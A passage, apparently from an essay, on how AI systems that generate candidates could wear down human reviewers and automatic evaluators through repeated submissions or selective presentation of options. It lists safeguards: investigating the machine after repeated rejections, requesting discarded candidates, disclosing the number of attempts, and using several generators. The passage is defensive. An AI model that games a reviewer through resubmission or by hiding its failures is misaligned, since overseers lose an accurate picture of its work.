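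Repeated submissions weaken the test further, just as a longer search is more likely to find a flaw in an automatic evaluator. A human reviewer can guard against this by treating repeated rejections as a reason to investigate the machine, instead of judging each version on its own.

Testers can also refuse every candidate, add their own, or ask for the ones the machine discarded. Knowing how many attempts were made to get a result helps too. When OpenAI published ten mathematical advances in August 2026, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that it had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. In October the company gave a total of about 4,000 problems tried, so readers could see that it had released results for fewer than one in ten.

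Using several generators would make it harder for one machine to control the options, provided they don't all miss the same candidates. The sociologist James Evans, who also spoke at the Santa Fe workshop, had tuned AI systems to suggest scientific ideas that researchers were unlikely to reach, and found that many were still promising. People also narrow the range of candidates, so a machine built to generate ideas they would miss could give them more to choose from.
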